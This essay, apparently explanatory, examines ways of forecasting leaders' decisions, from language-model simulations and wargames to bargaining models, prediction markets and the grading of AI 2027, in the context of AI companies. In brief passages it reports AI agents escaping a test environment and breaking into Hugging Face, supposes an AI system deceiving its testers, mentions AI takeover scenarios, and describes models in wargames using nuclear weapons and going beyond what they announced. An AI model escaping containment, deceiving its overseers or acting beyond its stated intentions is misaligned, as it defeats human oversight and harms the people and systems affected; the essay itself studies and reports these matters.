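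Giving every leader the same goal is a strong assumption. OpenAI's directors said Altman's lack of candour had hindered them in their responsibilities, but a simulated director who mainly wants good oversight has no way to win. The simulation also includes only individual leaders, so a letter from hundreds of employees, one of the main pressures on the real board, could enter it only as a news item.

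Fable Studio has a commercial interest in dramatic results because it plans to connect the simulation to Showrunner, its product for generating television-style episodes. Johnson and colleagues argue that realistic agents need more conflict and deception. That may be true of a boardroom struggle, but it also fits the company's commercial interest.

The dates in *Wargames* are also wrong. One passage puts the crisis in November 2024 and another in September 2023. These may only be slips in the write-up, but the start date is set for each run, and an agent given the wrong year might have drawn on events that had not yet happened.

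### What does four out of 20 show?

Johnson and colleagues say their result illustrates how unlikely Altman's return was. That follows only if the simulation is accurate, and a single real event can't establish whether it is.

Suppose one simulation gives Altman a 20% chance of returning and a second gives him 80%. He did return, which was four times as likely under the second. Someone who had trusted the two equally should now think there is an 80% chance that the second is the better one, because 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8. That still leaves a 20% chance that the first is better.

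Fable Studio also ran its simulation only 20 times. With thousands of runs, the share in which Altman returned could plausibly have been anywhere from 6% to 44%.

The 20% figure therefore doesn't show that Altman's return was unlikely, or that the model is a poor one. Testing the model would require many similar cases. If it gave each of ten dismissed executives a 20% chance of returning and seven of them came back, the model would almost certainly be wrong, because if its estimates were accurate, seven or more would return less than one time in 1,000.

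With only one case, how the runs reached each ending is more informative than how many reached it. If Altman's agent returned because the staff threatened to leave and an investor offered them jobs, the simulation captured something important. A return caused by one persuasive phone call would match the real ending but not the reasons for it.

### Leader chatbots and Snow Globe

The Star's *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a syndicated *New York Times* report, describes a CIA tool that lets analysts talk to virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. The agency developed it over two years to help predict leaders' behaviour. Its chief technology officer praised how quickly and cheaply the agency put it into use, but gave no figures for accuracy. Analysts can use such a chatbot to rehearse a conversation or find a question nobody had asked, even if its forecasts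 are poor. But a fluent answer in a leader's voice may seem better founded than the written profile behind it.

Snow Globe is a system for playing open-ended wargames with language models. In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit investment fund that the CIA helped to found, built it and has tested it with the agency. In *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System*, Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues (2025) explain that the team made personas of historical foreign leaders from public sources such as Wikipedia. They report that including personas can significantly change the course of a game, but this doesn't show that the personas behave like the real leaders.

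For their first joint game, in April 2025, six people responded to a fictional crisis with help from AI assistants. The assistants had personas such as Pacifist, Aggressor and Strategist, so the game tested advisers rather than simulated leaders. The players rated the experience 4.25 out of 5, and everyone who answered the survey agreed that their assistant "seemed accurate". Three-quarters said the assistants had helped. Three-quarters of six isn't a whole number, so probably only four people replied.

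The problems in the trial before that game are more useful to a designer. The team had surveyed the participants and given each a personalised assistant, but the assistants behaved surprisingly alike. Mistral 7B, the small model used in the trial, also tended to recommend diplomatic negotiation even when its persona called for something else. GPT-3.5, a larger model, did this less.

### Early comparisons with human experts

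Two studies from 2024 compared language models with human players. The models they tested are long out of date, but the comparison with experts is still valuable.

*Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes a game at George Mason University about a crisis in the Taiwan Strait. People played one committee of American security officials, and GPT-4 played every member of the other. The human committee threatened force and used cyberattacks, while GPT-4's committee tried to calm the crisis. The people playing China backed down against the human committee, but against GPT-4's committee they attacked two Taiwanese-held islands and prepared to invade Taiwan.

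This was a single game, and the China team was present for some of the human committee's discussions. GPT-4 also played only generic roles and had no information about the people on the other committee. It still suggested some useful measures, including evacuation plans, that the human players said they would probably have considered and often adopted.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a much larger comparison, in which 214 security experts played through a Taiwan Strait crisis in 48 teams and three GPT models then simulated similar teams. The models chose about half of the 21 possible actions as often as the experts did. But they could also be more aggressive than the experts, the opposite of what happened at George Mason.

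In the most important result for modelling leaders, Lamparth and colleagues described every member of a simulated team as a strict pacifist, then as an aggressive sociopath, and found that the teams' decisions did not differ significantly. The simulated players also rarely disagreed, even when the prompt told them to debate. The researchers call this "farcical harmony", and it would mean that a simulated Halden board rarely split 3–2.

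### Newer models in nuclear crises

Newer models argue far more convincingly, but their own tendencies still seem to matter more than the character they play. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. The models played President Alpha, who was cautious, intellectual and worried about looking weak, and Premier Beta, who was dramatic, unpredictable and willing to take big risks.

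On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

Every model played both leaders, and Payne found that each kept its own style whichever side it played. Claude built trust when little was at stake and then went further than it had announced. Gemini was erratic throughout, and GPT-5.2 was restrained unless it faced a deadline. If the personas had determined the models' behaviour, different models should have behaved alike when playing the same leader.

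| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

The table leaves out three games in which a model played itself. It also shows that no model behaved the same way throughout. GPT-5.2's highest level of escalation in a game was typically 175 without a deadline and 900 with one, on a scale that ends at 1,000. A designer who tested a simulated president only in open-ended crises would have badly misjudged how it would behave with a launch deadline.

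Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to support every finding. The deadline games also used different crises from the others, so something besides the deadline may have caused part of the change. Alpha and Beta had different armies as well as different personalities, so the games don't cleanly test the effect of personality. A cleaner test would swap the personalities and keep each side's army the same.

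There are other reasons not to read the games as forecasts of human leaders. At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95% of them, although no leader has done so in a crisis since 1945. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Alpha and Beta come from a setting based on the early Cold War and strongly resemble John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev, who both made concessions to end the Cuban missile crisis. The rules also affected the results. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars began when a random "accident" turned GPT-5.2's choice into a more extreme one.

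### Simulated AI companies in a race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) used a problem closer to Halden's. Language models played the executives of two to five companies racing to develop AI. In each round, a company could develop safely and advance one step, or develop unsafely and advance one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, so nobody knew which round would be the last.

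The company in front at the end won a large prize but might then suffer a disaster, with a probability of

maximum risk × (unsafe rounds / all rounds)

where the maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%. Suppose Halden develops unsafely in six of nine rounds with a maximum risk of 60%. If it wins, it has a 0.6 × 6/9 = 40% chance of losing the prize and everything else it has earned. A company that loses the race faces no such risk, however reckless it was.

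Some prompts described an executive's appetite for risk on a six-level scale. Others said the executive believed in mutual restraint, or believed that companies succeed only at each other's expense. In races with three or more companies, the model and the persona both affected whether the companies in front or those behind took more risks. A designer who found with one model that an impatient Petrie takes more risks when she is behind might find the opposite with another.

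Pham and colleagues also checked whether the models understood the game. Some could state the rules but were poor at tracking the race or calculating expected winnings, and giving them the correct arithmetic could change their later choices. A simulated executive may therefore look reckless because the model miscalculated. The game is deliberately simple, and Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory, but the check is worth copying. Before interpreting anything Petrie's agent does, the designer should ask it who can overrule her, how far behind the rival is and what happened in the previous round.

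### When every persona becomes the same person

A persona can change how an agent talks without changing what it decides. Gemini wrote about its "intuitive with bravado" style, a phrase copied from Beta's profile. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026), a study of simulated shoppers, distinguishes sounding like a person from "decision fidelity", or making the choices real people make. The same distinction applies to leaders. A simulated Petrie may be blunt, impatient and scornful of outside testers, but still delay the launch every time because the underlying model is cautious.

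Designers can check for this by running opposite personas through the same scenario, then repeating the test with a different model. Suppose a patient Petrie launches in 14 of 20 runs and an impatient Petrie in 15, but with a second model they launch in only 3 and 4. The choice of model then affected the results far more than Petrie's character did.

Even when personas change one model's decisions, they may not affect another model in the same way. *MatrAIx* (2026) compared how three models responded to the same personas of ordinary people. In 22 comparisons between pairs of models, a persona's effect was in the same direction 14 times, and chance alone would produce at least that much agreement about one time in seven. Two of the models, GPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8, did no better than guessing at reporting the age group of the person they were playing.

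A persona may also fade during a long run. *Point of Order* (2025), which simulates speakers at public meetings, measures this by comparing the first 10% of each simulation with the last 10%. Fable Studio found that long runs accumulated invented facts and contradictions, so a designer should also check the agents' memories against the event log.

More detailed prompts may help. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) had language models predict the votes of real politicians. The models leaned towards the centre-left, but they were easier to steer when given extra information about a politician or when made to reason in their own words before choosing an answer. Parliamentary votes are a good test because they are numerous and each has a recorded result. Decisions by AI company heads are much rarer, and outsiders often never learn which options those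 leaders rejected.

### When the model already knows the ending

Fable Studio ran its simulation about a year after the real crisis, so the language model's training data may have included coverage of Altman's return. He returned in few of the runs, which suggests that the agents weren't simply repeating history. But the coverage could have affected how they portrayed each person, including traits that journalists attributed to people only after they knew the result.

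Sometimes this failure is easy to see, as when an agent mentions something that hasn't happened yet. More often, the simulation does suspiciously well on famous cases. Changing the names may not be enough, since a company whose staff nearly all threaten to follow their dismissed chief executive is still recognisable. The designer can give the model the disguised description, ask which real event it resembles, and reject the case as a test if the model answers correctly.

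A better test uses decisions made after the model's training data ends and gives the model no internet access. The designer should save the forecasts before the result is known. Human role-players have been right about 62% of the time in tests on past conflicts, and a simulation would need the same kind of test before anyone could say whether it does better.

### Sensitivity to wording

Lamparth and colleagues found that simulated teams became more aggressive when the models wrote out a discussion before deciding. Adding the president's priorities, which included avoiding escalation, made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on Chinese ships. Pham and colleagues found that changing only how the models had to express their answers could also alter later choices.

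For Halden, the designer could write five versions of the prompt that contain the same facts. One might list "delay" before "launch", and another might call the options A and B. If the launch rate ranges from 15% to 70% across the five, the wording is determining the outcome. A real deadline, unlike a change in wording, changes Petrie's situation and should affect her decision.

### False precision from many runs

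A simulation can be run thousands of times, so its figures can be very precise. If Petrie launches in 20% of 2,000 runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 18% to 22%. But this interval describes how one model responds to one prompt. The real chance that someone like Petrie would launch could be well outside it, and more runs would not reveal the error.

The designer would learn more by combining five wordings with four models and running each of the 20 versions 100 times. If the launch rate varied from 5% to 60% across those versions, the designer should report that range alongside the average. Even this range may be too narrow, because companies train their models on similar text in similar ways, so all four could share the same mistake.

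## Putting numbers on a leader's choices

Whether people or language models play Petrie, the organisers get a count, such as six launches in ten sessions. To estimate the chance of an accident at Halden, a forecaster also needs to estimate how likely the real company head is to resemble the Petrie on the role sheet and how much more dangerous a launch is than a delay.

### Breaking a forecast into parts

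One formula combines these estimates:

P(outcome) = Σ P(type) × P(choice given type and situation) × P(outcome given choice)

The symbol Σ means adding up the terms for every combination of leader type and choice. Suppose the forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that Petrie is patient and a 60% chance that she is impatient. A patient Petrie would launch on Friday 30% of the time and an impatient one 90% of the time. A serious accident follows 10% of launches and 4% of delays.

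| Type | Choice | Calculation | Contribution to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Launch | 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.10 | 1.2% |
| Patient | Delay | 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.04 | 1.1% |
| Impatient | Launch | 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.10 | 5.4% |
| Impatient | Delay | 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.04 | 0.2% |

The total is about 8%. The leader effect is the gap in how often the two Petries launch, multiplied by the gap in risk between launching and delaying: (0.9 − 0.3) × (0.10 − 0.04) = 3.6 percentage points. If launching were only one percentage point riskier than delaying, the same gap in how often they launch would produce an effect of just 0.6 points.

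The formula assumes that a leader's type affects the outcome only through the choice. That may be wrong if an impatient Petrie who agrees to a delay spends the time on advertising instead of testing. The forecaster can fix this by splitting "delay" into "delay and test" and "delay without testing".

Other people also react to the type of leader they think they face, and their reactions belong in the "situation" part of the formula. Bueno de Mesquita (2011), in *Applications of Game Theory in Support of Intelligence Analysis*, gives the example of a militant group deciding whether to seek talks with a government. The group values a deal at 100, another attack at 40, and being ignored or suppressed at 0. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that the government will compromise, talks are worth 50 and the group tries them. If the government vows never to negotiate and the group lowers its estimate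 to 30%, talks are worth only 30, so the group attacks. The government's real intentions could be the same in both cases. Halden's rival might rush its launch because it believes Petrie is impatient, even if she isn't.

### One vote on a committee of ten

A committee member's choice matters only if it changes the result. In *AI 2027*, a ten-member committee splits 6–4. If a committee of that size needs six votes to slow a project, and each member independently has a 50% chance of voting to slow, the motion passes with probability 0.377. This is below one half because a 5–5 tie lets the project continue.

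Now fix one member's vote and leave the other nine to chance.

| The fixed member | Votes needed from the other nine | Chance that the motion passes |
|---|---|---|
| Votes to slow | 5 | 0.500 |
| Votes to continue | 6 | 0.254 |

The difference, 0.246, is the chance that exactly five of the other nine vote to slow, the only case where this member's vote decides the outcome. Suppose continuing carries a 30% risk of disaster and slowing carries 10%. Replacing a member who would certainly vote to continue with one who would certainly vote to slow reduces the risk by 0.246 × 20, or 4.9 percentage points.

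Real replacements are seldom so extreme. If the new member would vote to slow 70% of the time and the old one 30%, the risk falls by only 2 points. The other members' leanings matter even more. If each of them has a 30% chance of voting to slow, the chance that exactly five of the nine do so falls to 0.074, and even the extreme replacement reduces the risk by only 1.5 points.

### When members vote together or one person decides

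Committee members rarely vote independently, because they read the same test results and talk to each other. How this affects a single member's importance depends on why the votes are correlated.

Suppose the members share a source of evidence. Half the time the evidence is alarming, and each member votes to slow with probability 0.8. The other half it is reassuring, and each votes to slow with probability 0.2. Each member still votes to slow half the time, but close votes become rare, and the chance that any one member is pivotal falls from 0.246 to 0.041. Replacing a member now reduces the risk by less than 1 point. A forecaster would do better to study the evidence the committee will see than the personalities of its members.

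The opposite happens if members follow a leader. Suppose three of them always copy the company head, while the other six vote independently. If the head votes to slow, only two of the six have to agree, and the motion passes with probability 0.891. If the head votes to continue, the motion passes only if all six vote to slow, which has probability 0.016. The head's choice therefore changes the chance of slowing by 0.875 and the risk by 17.5 points, nearly the 20 points it would be if the head decided alone.

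Voting records can't easily distinguish members who share evidence from members who copy the head, since both groups may vote as a bloc. Role-play may help, because organisers can tell the head's player to change sides and see who follows.

### Bueno de Mesquita's bargaining model

Many decisions have more than two possible answers, and people settle them by bargaining. For example, Halden's leaders might argue about how many weeks to delay. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist at New York University, has spent decades forecasting such decisions from three facts about each person involved: the position they are currently arguing for, the most influence they could exert, and the issue's salience, or how high a priority it is for them.

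The simplest forecast is an average in which people with more influence and more interest in the issue count for more:

forecast = Σ(influence × salience × position) / Σ(influence × salience)

Here is an invented example for five people arguing about Halden's launch.

| Person | Influence | Salience | Weight | Preferred delay (weeks) | Weight × delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrie | 100 | 0.90 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
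| Largest investor | 60 | 0.50 | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Ruth Dunmore, director | 50 | 0.60 | 30 | 3 | 90 |
| Safety lead | 30 | 1.00 | 30 | 10 | 300 |
| President Whitcomb | 80 | 0.25 | 20 | 9 | 180 |
| Total | | | 200 | | 600 |

The forecast is 600 / 200, or a three-week delay. A more patient head who wanted four weeks would raise it to 4.8 weeks. If Whitcomb made the launch her top priority, with a salience of 1, the forecast would rise to 4.4 weeks even with Petrie in charge. A president's attention can therefore matter almost as much as the company head's character.

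*An introduction to the KAPSARC Toolkit for Behavioral Analysis (KTAB)* (2015) explains the theory behind another possible forecast, the position of the median voter. The median here is the investor's one week, which has half the total weight on either side. The average is higher because the safety lead and Whitcomb want very long delays. If the five would decide by something like a majority vote, the median is the more natural forecast.

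Neither forecast accounts for legal powers. If Petrie can launch on Friday without anyone's consent, there may be no delay at all. Averaging can also produce an option nobody would choose, such as half a treaty.

Bueno de Mesquita's full model adds bargaining between every pair of people. For example, Petrie considers whether she would gain by challenging Dunmore. If she challenges him, Dunmore can give in or resist, and Petrie's chance of winning depends on how much support each can expect from everyone else. They clash if both expect to win, but if both recognise that Petrie is stronger, Dunmore moves part or all of the way towards her position. Everyone then takes up a new position and another round begins.

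*A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2011) introduced a newer version that adds a score for resolve, which is how strongly each player prefers holding firm to reaching an agreement. Players are also uncertain whether their opponents prefer coercion or compromise, and whether those opponents would fight back if coerced. They start by giving each possibility a 50% chance and revise their estimates as the bargaining continues.

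### The CIA's tests

The best-known evidence for the original model comes from Stanley Feder, a former CIA analyst, who reported that it was accurate about 90% of the time. He says in *The New Nostradamus*, a magazine profile of Bueno de Mesquita, that the agency made these forecasts before the events happened, which is a much better test than explaining decisions after the fact.

The number of tests is less clear. Feder mentions "scores of issues" in the profile, while Bueno de Mesquita attributes more than 1,200 tests to Feder in one 2011 publication and cites more than 1,700 cases in another. In the second, he also acknowledges that most of the assessments included no explanation of how accuracy was measured.

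Kesten Green, who ran the role-playing experiments, pointed out that the government analysts who supplied the model's data were also right about 90% of the time. But on Feder's stricter measure, the model hit the "bull's eye" in about 60% of cases, twice as often as the analysts. Feder also found that the model was right in the cases he examined where its forecasts differed from theirs. This suggests that running the analysts' knowledge through the model produced better forecasts than the analysts made on their own. Someone still has to judge each person's position, influence and salience, so the results don't show that the model could work without analysts.

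Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his studies of expert forecasting, made the broader objection that a high success rate means little if the questions are easy. *Judging Judgment* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2010) quotes him as saying that a 90% success rate is no achievement for someone forecasting that it won't rain in Phoenix. Bueno de Mesquita replied with a list of questions that were hard at the time, including who would replace Ayatollah Khomeini in Iran and whether the 1991 Soviet coup would succeed.

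The Iranian forecast is a fair example of the model at its best. In 1984 he predicted in print that Ali Khamenei and Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani would dominate Iranian politics, with Khamenei slightly ahead. Five years later Khamenei became supreme leader and Rafsanjani became president. One success can't establish an accuracy rate, but this forecast was specific, public and made well in advance.

Feder also used the model to judge whether leaders would stay in power. If it forecast a policy far from what the head of government wanted, he treated that leader as vulnerable. He reported that analysts predicted the fall of several governments this way. For Halden, the gap between the three-week forecast and Petrie's preferred Friday launch would be a reason to check whether her board might dismiss her.

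### Do simple averages do as well?

Tetlock's most important question was whether the model did better than averaging. The political scientist Christopher Achen tested this on 162 decisions in the European Union and found that the simple weighted average did at least as well as any of the more complicated models in the comparison.

Bueno de Mesquita later compared his new model with the alternatives on the same decisions and on nine others. The table gives the average error, on a scale of 0 to 100, when all players have equal influence, so only salience affects the weights.

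| Decisions | New model | Old model | Weighted average | Median position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 162 | 22.8 | 30.2 | 22.5 | 28.2 |
| The 37 with no existing policy to fall back on | 16.9 | 29.4 | 19.4 | 19.8 |
| Nine others, with scores for resolve | 8.9 | 21.5 | 11.8 | 29.4 |

The old model, which had the impressive record at the CIA, did worse than the weighted average in every row. Bueno de Mesquita argues that the European Union is a poor test because he designed his models for disputes in which people threaten each other, while EU members deal with each other constantly and trade favours. The new model narrowly beat the weighted average in the 37 decisions where he expected more conflict. Another team's bargaining model had an average error of 19.5 across the full set of decisions, lower than any error in the first row.

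The nine decisions with resolve scores are the most interesting for anyone modelling leaders, because resolve, or stubbornness, is close to a personality trait. When Bueno de Mesquita gave every player the same resolve score, the new model's error on those nine rose from 8.9 to 22.2, almost twice that of the simple average. Knowing who would hold firm seems to have made the model much more accurate. But nine decisions are very few, and if experts score resolve after seeing who gave way, the scores partly reflect the outcome the model is supposed to predict.

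*Judging Judgment* reports another test against a simple rule. Bueno de Mesquita gave the new model data from 1980 and had it forecast how democratic about 100 countries would be each year until 2008. Assuming that nothing would change was more accurate in the 1980s, and the model was generally more accurate after that. However, he introduced the model in 2009, so although it used only data from 1980, he already knew that the end of the Cold War had made many countries more democratic.

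For Halden, the weighted average is the sensible starting point because it takes a minute and anyone can check it. The forecaster should also vary the doubtful inputs. For example, if the safety lead's influence could be anywhere from 10 to 60, the forecast ranges from 2.2 to 3.9 weeks.

### Trying to reproduce the full model

The full model was also hard to check, because a company owned the code and Bueno de Mesquita never published it. In *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model* (2011), the Australian defence researchers Scholz, Calbert and Smith tried to rebuild the model from three decades of his articles. They found errors and inconsistent notation, and had to guess some of the steps.

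They largely reproduced the results of a 1994 example, in which ten European countries argued about how soon emission standards should apply to medium-sized cars. Bueno de Mesquita's published forecast was 8.35 years, or 9.05 if the countries were willing to prolong the negotiations. The actual figure was 8.83. The weighted average of the countries' starting positions was 7.4, so in this case the model's additional calculations improved the forecast.

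Scholz and colleagues could not, however, reproduce an example from 1997. Their version gave very different answers. Even in the emissions case, the forecast did not settle. It stayed at 9.9 years from the second round to the fifth, dropped to 7.4, then rose again. Changing one arbitrary setting, the probability that an opponent keeps their position if nobody challenges them, could turn a player's expected gain into a loss. Some of these problems may come from the reconstruction rather than the original model, but outsiders cannot tell without the original model's code. Scholz and colleagues concluded that it was too early to build the model into other software.

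Researchers can now use KTAB, an open-source alternative that includes a model similar to Bueno de Mesquita's 1997 version. *Analyzing Coalitions in China's Policy Formulation* (2016) applies KTAB to bargaining among the Chinese elite over state-owned energy companies. Critics can find and change doubtful assumptions in open code, but openness alone doesn't make the forecasts more accurate.

### Will the same person still be in charge?

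All these calculations assume that the forecaster knows who will hold the post. For an exercise set several years ahead, the forecaster should first estimate the chance that the current leader will have left. The usual starting point is a base rate, which is how often similar leaders have left in the past.

Large American companies replace roughly one chief executive in ten each year. At that rate, Petrie has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of still running Halden in five years. If four companies each have an independent 10% annual rate, the chance that all four chief executives are still in place after five years is 12%. Keeping every current leader in place for five years in a scenario is therefore a strong assumption.

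Founders who control their boards probably leave less often. Suppose a forecaster finds 40 companies run by such founders, follows each for five years and counts eight departures. That is eight departures in 200 company-years, or 4% a year. At that rate, the chance that four such founders all remain after five years rises to 44%. The narrower group resembles Petrie more closely, but one or two extra departures would noticeably change the rate.

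The forecaster then adjusts for what is known about the case, such as Petrie's health, her votes on the board and any dispute with investors. A yearly average can badly understate the risk during a crisis. It also doesn't reflect how her own decisions affect her risk of departure. For example, an accident after Friday's launch might get her dismissed.

### Prediction markets

A prediction market lets people bet on such questions. A typical contract pays $1 if Petrie stops being chief executive before the end of the year and nothing otherwise. A price of 12 cents implies a chance of about 12%. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, users of Manifold, a site where people bet play money, soon began betting on whether he would return.

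Market prices update quickly, and traders can profit by correcting a bad one. But a question about one executive may attract only a few traders, and an insider can know far more than the rest. Traders also need to know from the question's wording whether a dismissal counts if Halden's board takes Petrie back within days, as OpenAI's did with Altman.

Market prices are especially unreliable for unlikely events. Suppose the contract costs 3 cents and a trader thinks the true chance is close to zero. Betting against Petrie's departure means paying 97 cents now to receive $1 in a year, a return of about 3%. If a savings account pays 4%, the trader has no reason to bet, and the price stays at 3 cents. A forecaster shouldn't read much into the difference between a 1% and a 3% chance on a market like this.

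### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens. For example, traders in a prediction market might bet on whether Halden will delay its launch if Petrie leaves, and separately on whether it will delay if she stays. Traders get their money back on the bet whose condition isn't met.

Conditional estimates need to be reported with their conditions. For example, members of AI Futures Project gave a range of 2% to 20% for the chance of a company head becoming dictator, assuming that AI systems do not themselves take over. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance of avoiding an AI takeover would have to multiply these figures by 0.6, for an overall chance of 1.2% to 12%.

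Subtracting one conditional forecast from another can give a badly wrong estimate of the leader effect. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Halden's testers find proof that the system is deceiving them. If they do, the board dismisses Petrie half the time, and Halden delays 90% of the time. If they don't, the board dismisses her 5% of the time, and Halden delays 20% of the time. In each case, the chance of delay is the same whoever is in charge.

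In this example, the choice of leader has no effect on the delay. Yet accurate forecasters would put the chance of a delay at 70% if Petrie leaves and 28% if she stays, because her dismissal is a sign that the testers found something. Studies of real presidents face the same problem when one event changes both the leader and the policy.

Including the evidence in the question solves the problem here. Forecasters could estimate the chance of a delay if the testers find proof, first assuming that Petrie stays and then that she leaves. Both answers would be 90%, correctly showing that her staying or leaving makes no difference. The organisers may not know which evidence to include, so they could instead ask what would happen if she left for a reason unrelated to the launch, such as sudden illness. Few traders would bet on such an unlikely condition, but a small panel of forecasters could estimate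 the chance.

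## Comparing assumed leaders with what AI leaders did

Many exercises assume that company heads will race and that their governments will back them. In one ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps using a suspect system and the president refuses to stop. In 2026 the heads of real AI companies also faced warnings, and some slowed down for a while. A fair comparison of their conduct with this assumption starts with a forecast written before the event.

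### Scoring a forecast about a leader

A useful forecast names the person, the action, the deadline and the probability, as in "There is an 80% chance that Petrie launches the new system by midnight on Friday". A forecast that "Petrie will behave recklessly" is too vague to score.

The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and what happened:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

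The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. Suppose one forecaster has read Petrie's profile and another knows only her position.

| Forecaster | Chance of a launch | Score if Petrie launches | Score if she delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has read the profile | 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Knows only the position | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 each time. Squaring the gap penalises confident mistakes heavily, which rewards honest forecasts. A forecaster who believes the chance is 80% can expect to score 0.16 by saying so, but 0.20 by answering either 60% or 100%.

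One Friday's decision is weak evidence of whether the profile helps. Even if 80% is the right probability for every decision of this kind, the two forecasters would need scores on about 64 decisions before the expected gap between their average scores was twice its random error.

### How the AI 2027 team graded its predictions

The best-known attempt to grade an AI scenario is the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each measurable prediction, the team compared the actual pace of progress with the scenario's pace. Overall, progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace.

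| Subject | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a test of fixing software bugs | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The overall figure depends on how the team combined its grades. Seven of the 15 measurable predictions were about computing power, so the team averaged by category to stop that subject from dominating the result. A simple average of all 15 gives 75%.

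The 15 covered benchmark scores, the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, revenue, valuations, computing power and how much AI speeds up AI research, but none was about a leader's choice. The team also commented on the story passage by passage. One passage describes OpenBrain as wanting to win the races against China and its American rivals, but the team's comment discusses only how much AI was helping researchers. AI Futures Project also ran a forecasting survey for 2026 on benchmark scores, revenues, research speed and public opinion.

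This gap exists partly because the story's leaders decide very little in 2025. Their first big decision comes in mid-2026, when the General Secretary starts to nationalise Chinese AI research. To grade this prediction, the team would need to decide what counts as nationalisation, preferably before looking at what China did.

The team would also need to give probabilities. Eli Lifland, who worked on the scenario, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that the team wanted to give specific hypotheses even when a particular one was unlikely. A real leader who acts differently from the story therefore doesn't refute it. But if the team had given the Oversight Committee a 70% chance of voting to continue, readers could compare that figure with decisions at real companies.

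The finding about the leading company's advantage is relevant to leaders because a company two months ahead loses its lead sooner by pausing than one nine months ahead. If the racing assumption is right, real company heads should have been even less willing to slow down than the ones in the story.

### Separating the person from the situation

To interpret what a leader did, it helps to ask whether the act required a sacrifice and whether rivals in the same position did the same. Any type of leader can make a friendly statement, so such statements do little to tell leaders apart, whereas an impatient leader would avoid a delay that loses money. The situation probably explains the act if every rival acted alike, but the individual leader may explain it if they differed. This roughly addresses Greenstein's question of whether someone else in the same post would have acted differently.

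Comparing rival companies can mislead in both directions. Rivals are never in exactly the same position, so a difference in conduct may come from their finances or technology rather than their leaders. Similar conduct can also start with one person whom the others copy. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is trying to get other companies to copy its safety practices. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he finds that those companies then take more interest in the practice. If he is right, some similarities that seem to come from the companies' situation are due to a leader.

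### A dropped pledge and an open letter

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is what the racing assumption predicts. Anthropic lost little beyond some trust, and it was no longer bound by a promise that could have become very expensive to keep.

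OpenAI's safety policy that summer still included a similar promise to pause development if a system reached the highest risk level. The difference may mean that Anthropic's leaders cared less about safety, or that they were more candid about what any company would do under pressure. Leaders' promises are weak evidence of their priorities until keeping them requires a sacrifice.

By June the two companies seemed to want different things. Anthropic wanted the world to have the option to slow or pause AI development, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, should set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician, doubted Anthropic's sincerity and told Scientific American that he thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*).

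In late July, both companies endorsed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter signed by more than 1,200 employees of AI companies. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down yet (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the letter.

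Signing required little of the leaders, and they themselves blamed the situation, writing that each company was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares this pressure to the prisoner's dilemma. The timing also suggests that circumstances played a part. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A shock of that size could bring together people who had disagreed in June.

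But staff signed at different rates across the companies. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a count in which signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Elon Musk's xAI was conspicuously missing. Amodei's signature may have made it easier for his staff to sign, and Anthropic may also have hired more people who were already worried. A sceptic can still reply that asking for government tools lets every company keep racing until the tools exist.

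### OpenAI's pauses

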